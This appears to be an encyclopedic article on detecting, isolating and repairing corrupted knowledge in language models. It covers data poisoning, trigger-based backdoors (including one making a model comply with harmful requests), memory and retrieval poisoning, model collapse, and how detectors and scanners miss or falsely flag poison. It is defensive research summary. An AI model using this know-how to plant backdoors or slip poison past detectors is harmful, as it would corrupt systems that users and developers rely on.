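# Using a second AI system to find and quarantine corrupted knowledge in other models

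## Corrupted knowledge and the idea of a second model that finds it

Corrupted knowledge in a language model is false content or unwanted behaviour that the model has learned by accident or through an attack. It arises because language models learn from more text than any person could read, and much of what they write ends up in other models' training data. Researchers have proposed using a second AI system, called the detector, to find such corruption, isolate it from other systems and repair the damage. The model that the detector checks or protects is called the target model. A detector can examine the data that goes into the target, the target's answers, or its internals, meaning the numerical activity between input and output. The detector is usually also a learned model, so it may be vulnerable to whatever corrupted the target.

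### How a model acquires knowledge

A large language model acquires most of its knowledge in pretraining, when it learns to predict each next token (a word or part of a word) from the ones before it in a vast body of text, largely from the public web. After every error, the training process slightly adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output. Knowledge ends up spread across these parameters, so an engineer cannot simply look up what the model holds about eye diseases. Developers then fine-tune the model on a much smaller set of example conversations and on people's ratings of its answers, which turns a text predictor into an assistant. Hershkovitz (2026) argues in *Data Poisoning Primer* that an attacker could exploit both stages, because developers only partly curate the web text and the fine-tuning sets are narrow enough to be easier to influence.

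Text also reaches a model after training. Many chatbots use retrieval, which means they search the web or a store of documents when a question comes in and add what they find to the prompt. This changes the answer without changing the model's parameters. Schneier, in *Poisoning AI Training Data*, quotes a technology journalist who spent 20 minutes writing a web page that named him the best hot-dog eater in his profession. Leading chatbots were repeating the claim within 24 hours. Despite Schneier's title, the chatbots almost certainly found the page by searching, because a day is too short for a page to pass through a training run.

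Assistants that keep notes between sessions can also be corrupted through their memory. ITPro's *The hidden cost of data poisoning in machine learning* (2026) describes a Microsoft review of AI-related links in 60 days of email traffic, which found 50 distinct attempts by 31 companies to plant promotional instructions in an assistant's memory. The companies hid the instructions behind buttons that offered an AI summary of a page, and a typical instruction was to treat the brand as a trusted source. Microsoft counted attempts whether or not they worked, and said their effect varied by assistant and over time.

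Any of these channels can carry one model's output into another. A chatbot's article may become pretraining text for a future model, or a different chatbot may retrieve it the same day. Developers fine-tune small models on the answers of larger ones. Agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out multi-step tasks, send each other messages. Models linked in these ways form a model ecosystem, and a falsehood that enters it once can appear in systems whose developers never saw the original.

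### False facts, backdoors and gradual decay

The simplest kind of corruption is a false fact. In *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, Feltman interviews Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg who invented an eyelid condition called bixonimania, supposedly caused by too much screen light. She wrote about it in blogs and in two fake preprints, papers posted online before peer review. This was data poisoning, which means deliberately placing harmful examples where a model will learn from them, though she had ethics oversight and left plenty of clues. The lead author's name translates as "the Lying Loser", and the methods section states that the whole paper is made up.

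Hindustan Times' *The fake disease that fooled AI* dates the first posts to March 2024. By April, Microsoft's Copilot was describing the condition as relatively rare, and the answer engine Perplexity was giving its prevalence as one in 90,000. A peer-reviewed article then cited one of the preprints and presented bixonimania as an emerging condition. Osmanovic Thunström believes this citation further raised the disease's credibility with the chatbots. She attributes the episode mainly to the web crawls developers use to build training sets. But answers that appear within weeks look more like retrieval, and neither account distinguishes training from retrieval.

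Anyone who asks a model about bixonimania can see the false fact. A backdoor is harder to notice because it is a learned behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular cue, called the trigger. A model with a backdoor might refuse every dangerous request in testing but comply when a certain phrase follows one. Ordinary evaluation misses this because the testers don't know the phrase.

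Knowledge can decay gradually without an attacker. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) describes model collapse, which happens when each generation of models learns from the output of the one before. Rare content disappears first, and later the output narrows until it bears little resemblance to the original data. Sampling is part of the cause. If a fact has probability *q* of appearing in any one sentence, the chance that a sample of *M* sentences omits it is (1 − *q*)^*M*. For a fact that appears once in a million sentences, and a sample of a million, that chance is about 37%. A model that fits such a sample exactly gives the fact probability zero, and no later generation can recover it from model-written text alone.

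To test this on language models, Shumailov and colleagues took OPT-125m, a small model from Meta, and fine-tuned successive generations on text that the previous generation had produced from Wikipedia articles. They measured perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting a text. When they kept none of the original data, perplexity on real articles rose by 20 to 28 points from a starting value of 34. When they mixed a random 10% of the original data into each generation, performance declined only slightly. As a prediction of disaster, the result is now mostly of historical interest, because the same paper contained the remedy of keeping some human text and knowing which text it is. But the result does complicate the idea of a detector, since every document in a collapsing ecosystem may look fine, and the fault lies in what has gone missing from the collection.

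### How practical the threat is

Researchers long assumed that an attacker had to control some percentage of a model's training data, which for a large model would be an impractical amount of text. Souly, Rando and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025). They pretrained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, each on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents scattered at random through the data. For the two smaller sizes they also tried half and double the amount of clean text. They trained each combination three times, for 72 models in total.

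Each poisoned document consisted of some ordinary text, a trigger and then a run of random tokens. The attack succeeded if the model wrote normally without the trigger and produced gibberish after it, which the team measured as a jump in the perplexity of the output. A rise of 50 points was enough to make the text visibly broken. With 250 documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size, although the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. With 100 documents, the attack failed. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens.

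The absolute number of poisoned examples also mattered most in the team's other experiments. In one, a partly trained 6.9-billion-parameter model learned to switch from English to German when the trigger appeared. In another, the researchers fine-tuned Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests when given a trigger, and increasing the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 barely affected the attack's success.

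Producing gibberish on cue is easy to learn and fairly harmless, and ITPro's headline claim that fewer than 300 files can "mislead" a model goes beyond that result. Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complicated behaviours need more documents. They did not test models above 13 billion parameters, or whether a backdoor from pretraining survives the safety fine-tuning that a commercial model goes through before release. They also saw further clean training slowly weaken the language-switching backdoor. The study does undermine the belief that a large volume of clean data dilutes the poison. Getting poisoned text into the training data also looks unlikely to be the obstacle. Souly and colleagues cite earlier work by Carlini and others, who estimated that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of the text in Wikipedia, or about 0.27% of one widely used open training set. That 0.27%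 is more than a thousand times the share that sufficed in Souly and colleagues' study.

Some people are already trying to corrupt AI models. Futurism described the January 2026 launch of Poison Fountain, a campaign whose members say on their website that machine intelligence threatens the human species and that they intend to damage it. The campaign gives website owners links to hide in their pages. AI companies' crawlers that follow the links collect an almost endless supply of poisoned text, mostly code with logic errors and other bugs. The claim that the campaign's members work for major US AI companies rests on one anonymous source, who spoke to The Register. Nobody has reported a measured effect on any model, and developers may be able to filter the material out.

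Attacks on retrieval have had visible results. AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026) reports that members of a Reddit community with 46,000 followers coordinated posts saying President Trump had died of rabies, and that the AI summary in the search engine DuckDuckGo repeated the claim for some time. Reddit told AdNews that it already uses its own language models to detect coordinated fake posts, but it left this community alone because the posts were clearly satire. A human reader would recognize the satire, but the AI summary still repeated the claim, so a detector that looks only for intent to deceive would have missed the posts that caused the error. TechRadar objects that such campaigns add bad information to systems that already have trouble getting facts right.

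Outsiders have repeatedly put falsehoods into the answers of commercial chatbots, probably through retrieval in most cases, but the best evidence of poisoning during training comes from laboratories. Hershkovitz regards the danger as a matter of national security, yet still calls attacks on the training stages of deployed language models largely theoretical.

### Detect, diagnose, isolate, repair

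Proposals for a second model differ considerably, but most share four steps: detect the corruption, diagnose its source, isolate it, and then repair the target model or inoculate it against a repeat. No such system handled bixonimania, but the case shows what each step would require.

A detector could have caught the preprints before any chatbot used them. It would have found a university that does not exist, an acknowledgment thanking a professor at Starfleet Academy, and a plain statement that the study was invented. A malicious author would leave all of that out. The detector would then have only a new name for a condition, few mentions and one group of authors to go on, and a true discovery looks much the same in its first months. Describing any detector therefore takes two figures. The detection rate is the share of corrupted items that it flags, and the false alarm rate is the share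 of sound items that it flags. Suppose 250 poisoned documents sit in a collection of 100 million, and a detector has a detection rate of 99% and a false alarm rate of 1%. It will flag about 248 of the poisoned documents, along with about a million sound ones.

After a detector flags a chatbot for recommending an eye specialist for bixonimania, someone has to find out where the claim came from. One way to start is to switch off retrieval and ask again. If the false answer goes away, the source is probably the retrieved documents; if it persists, training has put the claim into the model's parameters. The search would lead to the blog posts and preprints, and also to the journal article that cited them. That article was not meant to plant false information, but it would have kept spreading the claim after the preprints were gone.

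Isolation, or quarantine, means keeping a suspect document, model component or agent from influencing anything else until somebody has cleared or repaired it. Here an operator would keep the posts, the preprints and the article out of search results and the next training set, but would not delete them, since the suspicion might be mistaken. The nearest thing to a quarantine that actually happened was the article's retraction. Qazinform's *Scientists invent fake illness and AI spreads it as real* identifies the journal as Cureus, and according to Hindustan Times, the journal retracted the article only after Nature, another journal, contacted it.

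Isolating the claim fixes most of the problem if it came in through retrieval alone, but a claim in the parameters requires a change to the model itself. About a month after Nature published a feature on the hoax, ChatGPT's reply to the Hindustan Times columnist was that it did not recognise bixonimania as a standard medical term and that the word might be a misspelling or a joke. That is better than a diagnosis, though a well-informed doctor would have said that the disease is a known hoax. OpenAI told reporters only that its current models give safer health information than earlier ones, and Google said that the bad answers had come from older models, but neither explained what had changed.

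Inoculation exposes a model to a controlled form of a fault, through training or prompting, so that the model resists the fault later. Its purpose here is to protect the model against the next invented disease. For instance, a developer might train the target model on fabricated preprints clearly labeled as false, in the hope that it learns to doubt a condition supported by only one obscure source. Too much of this could make the model doubt real discoveries.

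### The immune system as a model for computer security

The vocabulary of infection and inoculation comes from work on computer viruses in the 1990s. In *Self-Nonself Discrimination in a Computer*, Forrest, Perelson, Allen and Cherukuri (1994) borrowed a mechanism from the thymus, where the body destroys immune cells that react to its own tissue. Their program cut the protected data into short strings, which it treated as "self". It then generated random strings, discarded every one that matched self, and kept the rest as detectors. If a detector later matched something in the data, the data had changed. The method requires no prior knowledge of any virus, but it does require a self that stays the same. Program files meet that requirement, but a training set does not, because its purpose is to bring in new text.

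Kephart (1994), at IBM, proposed something closer to the four steps in *A Biologically Inspired Immune System for Computers*. When a machine showed signs of an unknown virus, the system released decoy programs for the virus to infect. It used the infected decoys to derive a way to remove the virus and a signature, which is a sequence of bytes that occurs in the virus and is very unlikely to occur in legitimate software. The machine then sent both to its neighbours. Infected neighbours passed the message on, and clean ones kept the signature as protection against later infection. Signatures work because a virus has to copy its code fairly exactly. A false claim can be reworded freely and remain false, so this approach, though appealing, would be hard to transfer to language models.

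### Where the proposals part ways

Supporters of screening want a model to check training data before the target learns from it, because keeping corrupted documents out avoids having to repair the target later. Others expect some poisoned data to get through anyway, so they focus on auditing the finished model by questioning it or reading its internals. A third group accepts that corruption will sometimes take hold and tries to confine it to documents or model components that engineers can remove. Advocates of inoculation would rather make the target resistant than depend on a monitor that catches everything. Designers of immune systems for groups of AI agents have returned to Kephart's network, with agents that monitor and warn one another.

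Others disagree with all of these views and think the important checks should not depend on a learned detector. They favour fixed rules, comparison with curated references (which one team has tried on poisoned medical text) and provenance, a verifiable record of where data or a model came from and whether anyone has altered it. Their main worry is correlated errors. The detector and the target have usually learned from much the same web, so they tend to make mistakes on the same items.

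## The case for screening training data with a model

Deleting a poisoned document before training is easier than removing what a model has learned from it. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) review the evidence in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* and conclude that knowledge is hard to remove or substantially change once a model has absorbed it. They are most concerned with open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, because a developer who discovers a fault after release cannot recall the copies. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) compares work on the data to inherently safe design, the engineering principle of removing a hazard from a product before adding guards against it.

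People read too slowly to screen a training corpus. For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues pretrained models on 500 billion tokens, a small amount by commercial standards. One person reading 250 words a minute would need roughly 12,500 working years to get through it all. A keyword search is fast enough, but matching the word "virus" doesn't show whether a page is about medicine or computer security. Supporters of screening conclude that only another model can judge a whole corpus by its meaning.

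Developers already run automated filters over their training data for other reasons. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes removing duplicates, sexual content and personal information from a pretraining corpus, with detection tailored to individual harms planned for later. A poison detector could run in the same pipeline. Developers might also share the detector, since none of them gains from having poison in its corpus. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) makes the same argument about material such as bioweapon protocols, saying that rival companies could pool their filters for it.

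### Judges and classifiers

The most direct detector is a large language model acting as a judge. A developer writes instructions defining what counts as corrupted, adds one document and asks for a verdict. The verdict can be a yes or no, or a score, such as the probability the model gives to the word "yes". The developer first tests the judge on documents that people have already checked, then picks a threshold score above which to flag a document. Lowering the threshold catches more corrupted documents but also flags more clean ones.

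Screening all the training data with a large judge takes a lot of compute. By a common rule of thumb, training a model takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, and running it on text without training takes about two. A judge as large as the target model would therefore add about a third to the compute needed for the training run.

The usual workaround is to have large models label a sample and then train a small classifier to reproduce the labels. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) used this method to find medical text. They had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 label documents as medical or not, then trained a classifier to predict those labels from the internal activity of a language model with only 224 million parameters. On web pages it had not seen, the classifier reached an F1 score of 0.94 out of 1. F1 combines the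 detection rate with precision, the share of flags that are right.

O'Brien and colleagues saved more computation by running a simple keyword test before the classifier. They wanted to remove text on dual-use biology, which has both peaceful and dangerous applications. A large model extracted a list of terms typical of the subject from 24,453 documents. Any training document with fewer than two of these terms passed without further review, and more than 90% did. The rest went to ModernBERT, a small text classifier trained on about 198,000 labelled examples. The classifier used 0.83% as much computation as training the model, and the whole filtering run took about a day and a half on 80 graphics processors.

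### Looking for outliers

Embedding methods look for documents that are unlike the rest. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model computes for a piece of text, and texts with similar content usually get similar lists. These methods are meant to work without the description of the fault that a judge requires or the examples used to train a classifier.

Activation clustering records the activity in a late layer of a model that has already trained on the suspect data, then uses it to sort the examples in each category into two groups. Poisoned examples that share a trigger often produce similar activity, so they may end up together in a small, tight group that an engineer can inspect and remove.

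Spectral signatures gives each example a score instead. Let *h* be an example's embedding and *m* the average embedding in its category. The method finds the direction *v* along which the embeddings vary most. The score is the square of *v* · (*h* − *m*), which measures how far the example lies from the average in that direction. If the poison has pushed many examples the same way, they get the highest scores, and the developer discards them and retrains the model.

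Researchers developed both methods for systems that sort images or other data into labelled categories. The methods are harder to apply to pretraining because a web corpus has no such categories, and 250 poisoned pages would have to stand out against the ordinary variety of the web. Both methods also need a model that has trained on the suspect data, so the developer must complete one training run before the cleaning starts.

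*Insider Training* (Draganov, Bhongade and colleagues) avoids that first run by taking embeddings from BERT, an existing general-purpose language model. The detector compares each example with its nearest neighbours in the suspect dataset and in a reference dataset known to be clean, then flags examples that are consistently closer to the suspect ones. This works only if the developer has a clean dataset of the right kind.

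### What filtering does to the target model

Removing bad documents helps little if the target model can learn the same knowledge from the rest. O'Brien and colleagues tested this by training 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on the full data and some on filtered data. When the models rated each possible answer separately, without seeing the alternatives, those trained on filtered data did no better than chance on the dual-use biology questions. Their scores on unrelated subjects did not fall.

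The team then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the filtered models on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text the filter had removed. The models resisted this for up to 10,000 training steps, more than ten times as long as models that had only received safeguards after training. This is the best evidence for filtering before training, because it shows that the effect of filtering is much more durable than that of safeguards added later.

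O'Brien and colleagues also added false information about the same subjects to the last phase of training, hoping to displace any remaining true knowledge. This gave no clear benefit over filtering alone, and it often raised the models' scores on the biology questions. The researchers suspect that their false documents, which a model had rewritten one by one, did not form a coherent set of beliefs. Deliberately making a model believe a whole body of false science may be harder than it sounds.

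Rathi and Radford filtered more precisely, using a classifier that marked individual tokens, so they could remove a medical passage and keep the rest of the page. With token filtering, their largest model, at 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an ordinary model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computation. When they removed whole documents instead, the figure was about 1/30. The effect grew with model size, which is encouraging for developers of much larger models. A developer screening for corrupted knowledge could likewise cut one planted paragraph from a long, otherwise sound article.

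Other results are less favourable. Casper and colleagues cite a study that found filtering ineffective in gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model. They conclude that filtering works well for whole fields of science or engineering but poorly for niche topics or simple tendencies such as toxicity. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also finds it more effective for broad domains than for narrow behaviours. Developers may also not discover that a filter is bad until the end of a long training run.

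O'Brien and colleagues showed that a model does not learn what their filter removes, but they did not test whether a filter can find planted falsehoods or backdoors. These are very narrow targets. The team could define dual-use biology and collect thousands of examples of it, but nobody has a comparable collection for a backdoor that has not been discovered.

Filtering the training data also doesn't affect what a model retrieves later. When O'Brien and colleagues put a relevant passage in the prompt, the filtered models could answer the biology questions well. Screening the pretraining corpus would not have stopped a chatbot from finding the bixonimania preprints through a search, so the developer would have to screen retrieved pages too.

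### Screening for machine-written text

Model collapse needs a different kind of filter because the problem is the mixture of documents, not any single document. *Machine-generated text detection prevents language model collapse* (Drayson, Yilmaz and Lampos, 2025) describes a detector that estimates whether a person or a machine wrote a text. It was trained on examples from 27 language models across ten kinds of writing. The detector was right about 95% of the time on similar material, and 86% on unfamiliar kinds of writing and on text from GPT-4, which was not in its training data.

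The team changed each text's odds of selection, so a wrongly suspected text became less likely to appear but could still be included. Deleting everything that looked machine-written would have made the 14% error rate a serious problem. If *q* is the estimated probability that a machine wrote a text, the text's chance of entering the next training set is proportional to (1 − *q*)^*b*, where *b* is at least 1 and a larger value favours human writing more strongly. A text could appear up to ten times, and the final set was one and a half times as large as the original pool.

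Drayson and colleagues ran this for ten generations on two small models, GPT-2 and SmolLM2. Models trained on the whole mixture without the detector got steadily worse, while those trained with it maintained their performance. In eleven of twelve comparisons, the final model's perplexity was between 1.5% and 7.4% lower with the detector than without it, and in the twelfth it was about 26% lower. When human and machine text were equally common, using the detector also gave better results than training on the human text alone, though some of that advantage may come from the larger training set.

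The models had only 117 million and 360 million parameters and were fine-tuned, not pretrained from scratch. Still, this is one of the few demonstrations of a learned detector preventing a form of corruption, and it worked even though the detector made many mistakes. The method does not address false claims as such. It would reduce the weight of an accurate summary written by a chatbot but leave a hoax written by a person at full weight.

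### How much poison the detectors found

Draganov and colleagues, at the research programme LASR Labs, tested three detectors on data that was actually poisoned. The poisoned examples were meant to make a model favour either turkeys or the United Kingdom. The first detector was the embedding method described above, and the second looked for words that were much more common than in clean data. The third was a judge, OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, which looked at all the examples together to list suspicious themes and then checked each example against the list. Listing themes this way is practical for a few hundred prompts, but no model can process a pretraining corpus all at once.

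The best result came from the embedding method on a dataset in which a quarter of the prompts were poisoned in favour of turkeys. It found 68% of the poisoned prompts and flagged 1% of the sound ones. The word counter found 32%, and the judge found 19%. When the poison concerned the United Kingdom, no detector found more than 23%, and the judge that reached this figure also flagged 16% of the sound prompts. In two further datasets, which contained only poisoned examples that never openly mentioned their subject, the detectors found between 2% and 16%, while discarding a random tenth of the data would have removed 10%.

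These are poor results, especially given how common the poison was. The study has not been peer reviewed, and it covers only two subjects and a few datasets, so other kinds of poison may be easier to find. Draganov and colleagues also tried two of the detectors, both set to flag 10% of sound examples, on a clean set of harmful requests of the kind developers use to teach a model to refuse. The embedding method flagged 13.6%, and the word counter flagged 77.6%. A false alarm rate measured on one dataset may therefore be badly wrong for another, and a web corpus contains many kinds of text.

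### Why most flags would be wrong

Suppose a detector performs far better than any of these, with a detection rate of 99% and a false alarm rate of 0.1%. If it screens a billion documents, 250 of them poisoned, it will catch about 248 of the poisoned ones and wrongly flag about a million sound ones, so only about one flag in 4,000 will be correct.

This happens because poisoned documents are so rare, which statisticians call a low base rate. If *p* is the share of documents that are poisoned, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false alarm rate, the share of flags that are correct is *pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*). When *p* is tiny, false alarms outnumber correct flags at almost any detection rate. For half of the flags to be correct in this example, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about one in four million. The problem gets worse as the training set grows, because the number of false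 alarms grows in proportion while the number of documents an attacker needs hardly grows, as Souly and colleagues found.

How much this matters depends on what the developer does with the flags. Spending a minute checking each flagged document by hand would take more than eight working years and confirm 248 poisoned documents. But removing every flagged document without checking would lose only 0.1% of the corpus. The stricter of O'Brien and colleagues' filters discarded more than 8% of the pretraining documents without measurable harm to unrelated abilities. A detector can therefore be worth using on a large pretraining set even if nearly all of its flags are wrong.

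The detector does not have to catch everything, because Souly and colleagues' attack failed when too few poisoned documents reached the model. If a detector removes 99% of the poison, an attacker who wants 250 documents to get through has to plant 25,000. That is a real obstacle, but the calculation assumes that the detector misses documents at random. An attacker who finds one kind of harmless-looking poison that the detector misses could use it in every document.

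The damage from false alarms depends on which sound documents are lost, as well as how many. The Alan Turing Institute's *Data Poisoning Detection* warns that false alarms tend to remove data that is legitimate but unusual. Such data includes the first reports of a real disease and most rare facts. Discarding 0.1% of a corpus at random does little damage, but if the same amount came from the only pages on a thousand obscure subjects, the model could be left ignorant of all of them.

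### Working backwards from a bad answer

A detector is much more likely to succeed once someone has seen the corrupted model misbehave, because the misbehavior narrows the search. *Beware What You Autocomplete* (Gao, Quan and colleagues, 2026) introduces CodeTracer, a tool for models that complete computer code. Fine-tuning such a model on poisoned public code can make it suggest insecure code whenever a trigger appears. CodeTracer starts when a user reports one of these suggestions, and it needs only the report and the fine-tuning files.

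First, a language model, GPT-4.1 by default, writes a structured summary of the fault, covering what makes the code unsafe, its general form and other ways of writing the same thing. Next, a smaller model computes embeddings for the suspicious code and for each function in the fine-tuning files. It ranks the files by their single most similar function, so a long file with only a few bad lines can still rank highly, and keeps the top 500. Finally, GPT-4.1 compares each of these files with the summary to check whether it contains the same unsafe behaviour.

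Gao and colleagues collected more than a million Python files from GitHub. For the main test, they added 20 poisoned files, or 140 for one type of attack, to 80,000 of the clean ones. Across eight types of attack and three kinds of security flaw, CodeTracer missed at most 3% of the poisoned files. A search took about 47 seconds and cost $0.33. Removing the files it identified cut the attacks' success rate from as much as 89% to 3% or less. In a separate test with eight million clean files, CodeTracer missed at most 2% of the poisoned files. Two attacks designed to evade it raised the miss rate to at most 5%.

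Detectors that searched the same kind of data without a reported fault did far worse. A language model looking for suspicious code missed between 62% and 89% of the poisoned files, depending on the attack. Two clustering methods, related to the outlier searches described earlier, missed between 55% and 91%. CodeTracer itself missed between 31% and 51% when Gao and colleagues removed its summary step. Much of its success therefore comes from knowing the reported fault.

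CodeTracer still wrongly flagged between 25 and 72 clean files per test, usually more than the number of poisoned files. The judging model was not especially accurate, since those false alarms amount to roughly 5% to 15% of the clean files it examined. At that rate, screening a billion documents would flag at least 50 million clean ones. CodeTracer avoids this by having the model judge only a shortlist, which limits the flags to 500, however large the collection. In the attacks with 20 poisoned files, shortlisting raised the share of poisoned files from one in 4,000 to about one in 25, and roughly a fifth to a half of the files the model then flagged were poisoned.

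Help Net Security's *A forensic tool for backdoored code completions in AI assistants* raises a fair doubt about the false alarms. All three security flaws in the study are common in ordinary code. Programmers switch off certificate checks, for example, with no intention of planting a backdoor. A low false alarm count is therefore convincing only if the clean test files include plenty of innocent code with the same flaws. A company whose files contain more such code than the test files should expect more false alarms. An innocent file with one of these flaws may still be worth removing, since it could teach the model to write insecure code, but flagging it would send an investigator after the wrong person.

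Help Net Security also notes that GPT-4.1 both writes the summary and judges the candidates, so a misunderstanding in the summary could carry over to the judgment. Gao and colleagues tried five other language models in its place, including one from Meta, and none missed more than 4% of the poisoned files. The greater limitation is that CodeTracer can do nothing until a user notices a bad suggestion and reports it honestly, which may never happen if only the attacker knows the trigger.

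## The case for examining the trained model and its answers

Only someone who holds the training data can screen it. A hospital that buys a diagnostic assistant, or a company that downloads an open-weight model, usually receives only the finished model. *ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) adds that whoever poisoned the data may have deleted it before an auditor arrives. Supporters of examining the model start from what the buyer has, which is the model's answers and sometimes its parameters.

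Developers who kept all their data also have reason to examine the finished model. Reading a document doesn't reveal what a model will learn from it, as O'Brien and colleagues found when their false biology documents backfired. Examining the model measures the result directly, whether the fault came from the web crawl, the fine-tuning set or someone who tampered with the parameters afterwards. There are also far fewer models than documents, so an engineer can follow up every flag.

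### Judging answers one at a time

The least demanding check needs only the target model's text output. In *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering*, Linzmayer and Elhadad (2026) tested whether a small model could tell when misinformation had influenced another model's medical decision. They added one false sentence to each of 8,627 multiple-choice questions. In one version, the sentence was a fabricated clinical claim that supported a particular wrong option. In the other, it only asserted that the wrong option was correct.

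All three target models were easy to mislead. Without the false sentence, DeepSeek's R1-Distill-Qwen-14B chose that wrong option 12% of the time, OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b 8%, and OpenAI's commercial GPT-5.4 5%. Fabricated evidence raised these figures to 63%, 43% and 21%. The bare assertion raised them further, to 73%, 62% and 49%.

The detector, GPT-4.1-mini, read the original question, without the false sentence, and either the target's final response or its reasoning trace, the working that some models write out before they answer. The detector was not given the correct option. It rated from 0 to 100 how likely it was that something outside the clinical evidence had influenced the decision.

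Linzmayer and Elhadad gave the detector two prompts. The unguided prompt contained only general instructions. The guided prompt added a list of warning signs, such as an appeal to a guideline or test result that the case doesn't mention, or a conclusion that goes further than the reasoning supports. They compared the prompts on 1,153 of the questions and set the threshold so that the detector flagged 5% of the answers given without any false sentence. The table shows the share of corrupted decisions the detector caught.

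| What the detector read | Unguided prompt | Guided prompt |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 14B, reasoning trace | 18% | 41% |
| DeepSeek 14B, response | 18% | 32% |
| gpt-oss-120b, reasoning trace | 46% | 78% |
| gpt-oss-120b, response | 9% | 23% |
| GPT-5.4, response | 11% | 19% |

The 78% is impressive for a small detector reading a stronger model's work, but it is probably too high. The researchers wrote the guidance after studying the same data they tested it on. The detector also had a clean copy of the question, so any claim from outside the case stood out. The unguided 46% is a safer estimate for the gpt-oss traces.

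The gap between traces and responses is more convincing because the researchers compared both for the same decisions. Depending on the model and the kind of false sentence, 81% to 98% of traces mentioned the sentence, compared with 7% to 90% of responses. OpenAI withholds GPT-5.4's trace, and other developers of leading models also withhold theirs. A hospital that uses such a model has to rely on the response, where the detector did worst.

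Even an open trace does not always mention the false sentence. To study how the sentence influenced traces that left it out, Linzmayer and Elhadad selected 40 from the DeepSeek model. They cut each trace at regular intervals, attached the opening part to the clean question, and had the model finish the reasoning 30 times. The chance of the wrong answer typically reached 50% about a third of the way through the trace after fabricated evidence, and about 70% of the way through after a bare assertion. A late change leaves a detector less text to work with, though models may also settle on ordinary answers late. The detector did worse on output that never mentioned the false sentence, with every model and prompt tested.

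False alarms are a problem here too. If misinformation corrupts 1% of a hospital's answers, and a detector catches 78% of those but wrongly flags 5% of the rest, only about one in seven of its flags will be correct. With the unguided results for GPT-5.4, about one in 46 would be correct.

This detector also looks for outside influence rather than falsehood. Among answers given without a false sentence, it scored a wrong answer above a right one only 51% to 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The guided prompt includes an instruction not to count a medically wrong answer as suspicious if no outside claim is behind it. The detector might therefore catch a chatbot that repeats the bixonimania claim from a retrieved web page. But a model that had learned the claim in training would present it as ordinary medical knowledge, and the detector would have little basis for flagging it.

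### Accepting or rejecting decisions with a guarantee

GPT-4.1-mini's scores do not guarantee how it will perform on the next case. *Weakly Supervised Learners for Correction of AI Errors with Provable Performance Guarantees* (Tyukin, Tyukina and colleagues, 2024) describes correctors, small systems that accept or reject each decision of a larger AI without retraining it. A corrector comes with a minimum probability that it will accept a correct decision and a minimum probability that it will reject a wrong one. A rejected case can go to a person or to another model.

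To build a corrector, a developer needs labelled cases that the AI did not train on, grouped by the answer the AI gave. For each answer, a simple formula turns the AI's internal activity on a case into one number, preferably a lower one when the AI is wrong. The developer then picks a threshold so that a chosen share Δ of the known errors falls at or below it. The corrector rejects any decision whose number is at or below the threshold.

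The guarantee comes from asking how misleading a sample of known errors could be. Suppose there are *M* of them. The chance that the share of errors below some threshold differs by more than ε between the sample and the whole population is at most 2e^(−2*M*ε²). The probability of rejecting a new error is therefore at least

(Δ − ε)(1 − 2e^(−2*M*ε²)),

using whichever ε makes this largest. The same reasoning applied to known correct decisions limits how often the corrector rejects a good answer. With 1,562 known errors and a Δ of 96%, the formula guarantees that the corrector will reject at least 91% of new errors. With 45 known errors and a Δ of 78%, the guarantee drops to 54%.

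Tyukin and colleagues tried this on an image classifier that sorts broken Roman pottery into five types. On test images, the corrector let through 58% of the errors for one type and 73% for another, exceeding the bounds of 39% and 46%. The researchers attribute the excess to the small number of test errors for these types, 12 and 15. They had also used the same data to choose the scoring formula and the threshold, which the theorem does not allow.

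The corrector was also very cautious. The classifier alone was right on about 42% of the 887 test images. The corrector accepted only 157 of the classifier's decisions, of which 108 were right. Accuracy on the accepted images was therefore 69%, but the corrector also rejected most of the classifier's correct answers.

Correctors work better on decisions with a fixed list of possible answers, such as choosing a diagnosis code, than on a chatbot's free text. Their guarantee also assumes that future cases resemble the labelled ones. An attacker with a backdoor can break that assumption by using the trigger, since the developer's labelled cases are unlikely to contain it.

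*Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (2026) describes a method that drops this assumption. An AI proposes a series of decisions, each with a confidence score from the AI itself or a separate model. A policy selects some of them for an auditor to review, and only the review reveals whether a decision was wrong. Over a long series, the policy keeps the share of decisions that are both wrong and unreviewed at or below a chosen level, even if an adversary picks the cases in response to earlier reviews. The guarantee covers the series as a whole, so any single decision could still be a serious mistake. It also depends on an auditor who can recognise an error, and a false claim that has reached the medical journals might fool the auditor too.

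### Microsoft's scanner for backdoors

A buyer who only watches a model's answers may not discover a backdoor until an attacker uses it. *The Trigger in the Haystack*, by Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft (2026), presents a scanner that searches for the backdoor's trigger before anyone deploys the model. The scanner works because language models memorise parts of their training text. In their tests, models with backdoors reproduced the poisoned examples more accurately than the clean ones.

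The scan starts by extracting this memorised text. The scanner gives the model only the marker that normally comes just before a user's message, and the model writes a message to follow it. Repeating this with 510 different sampling settings produces text that often contains whole poisoned examples, including the trigger.

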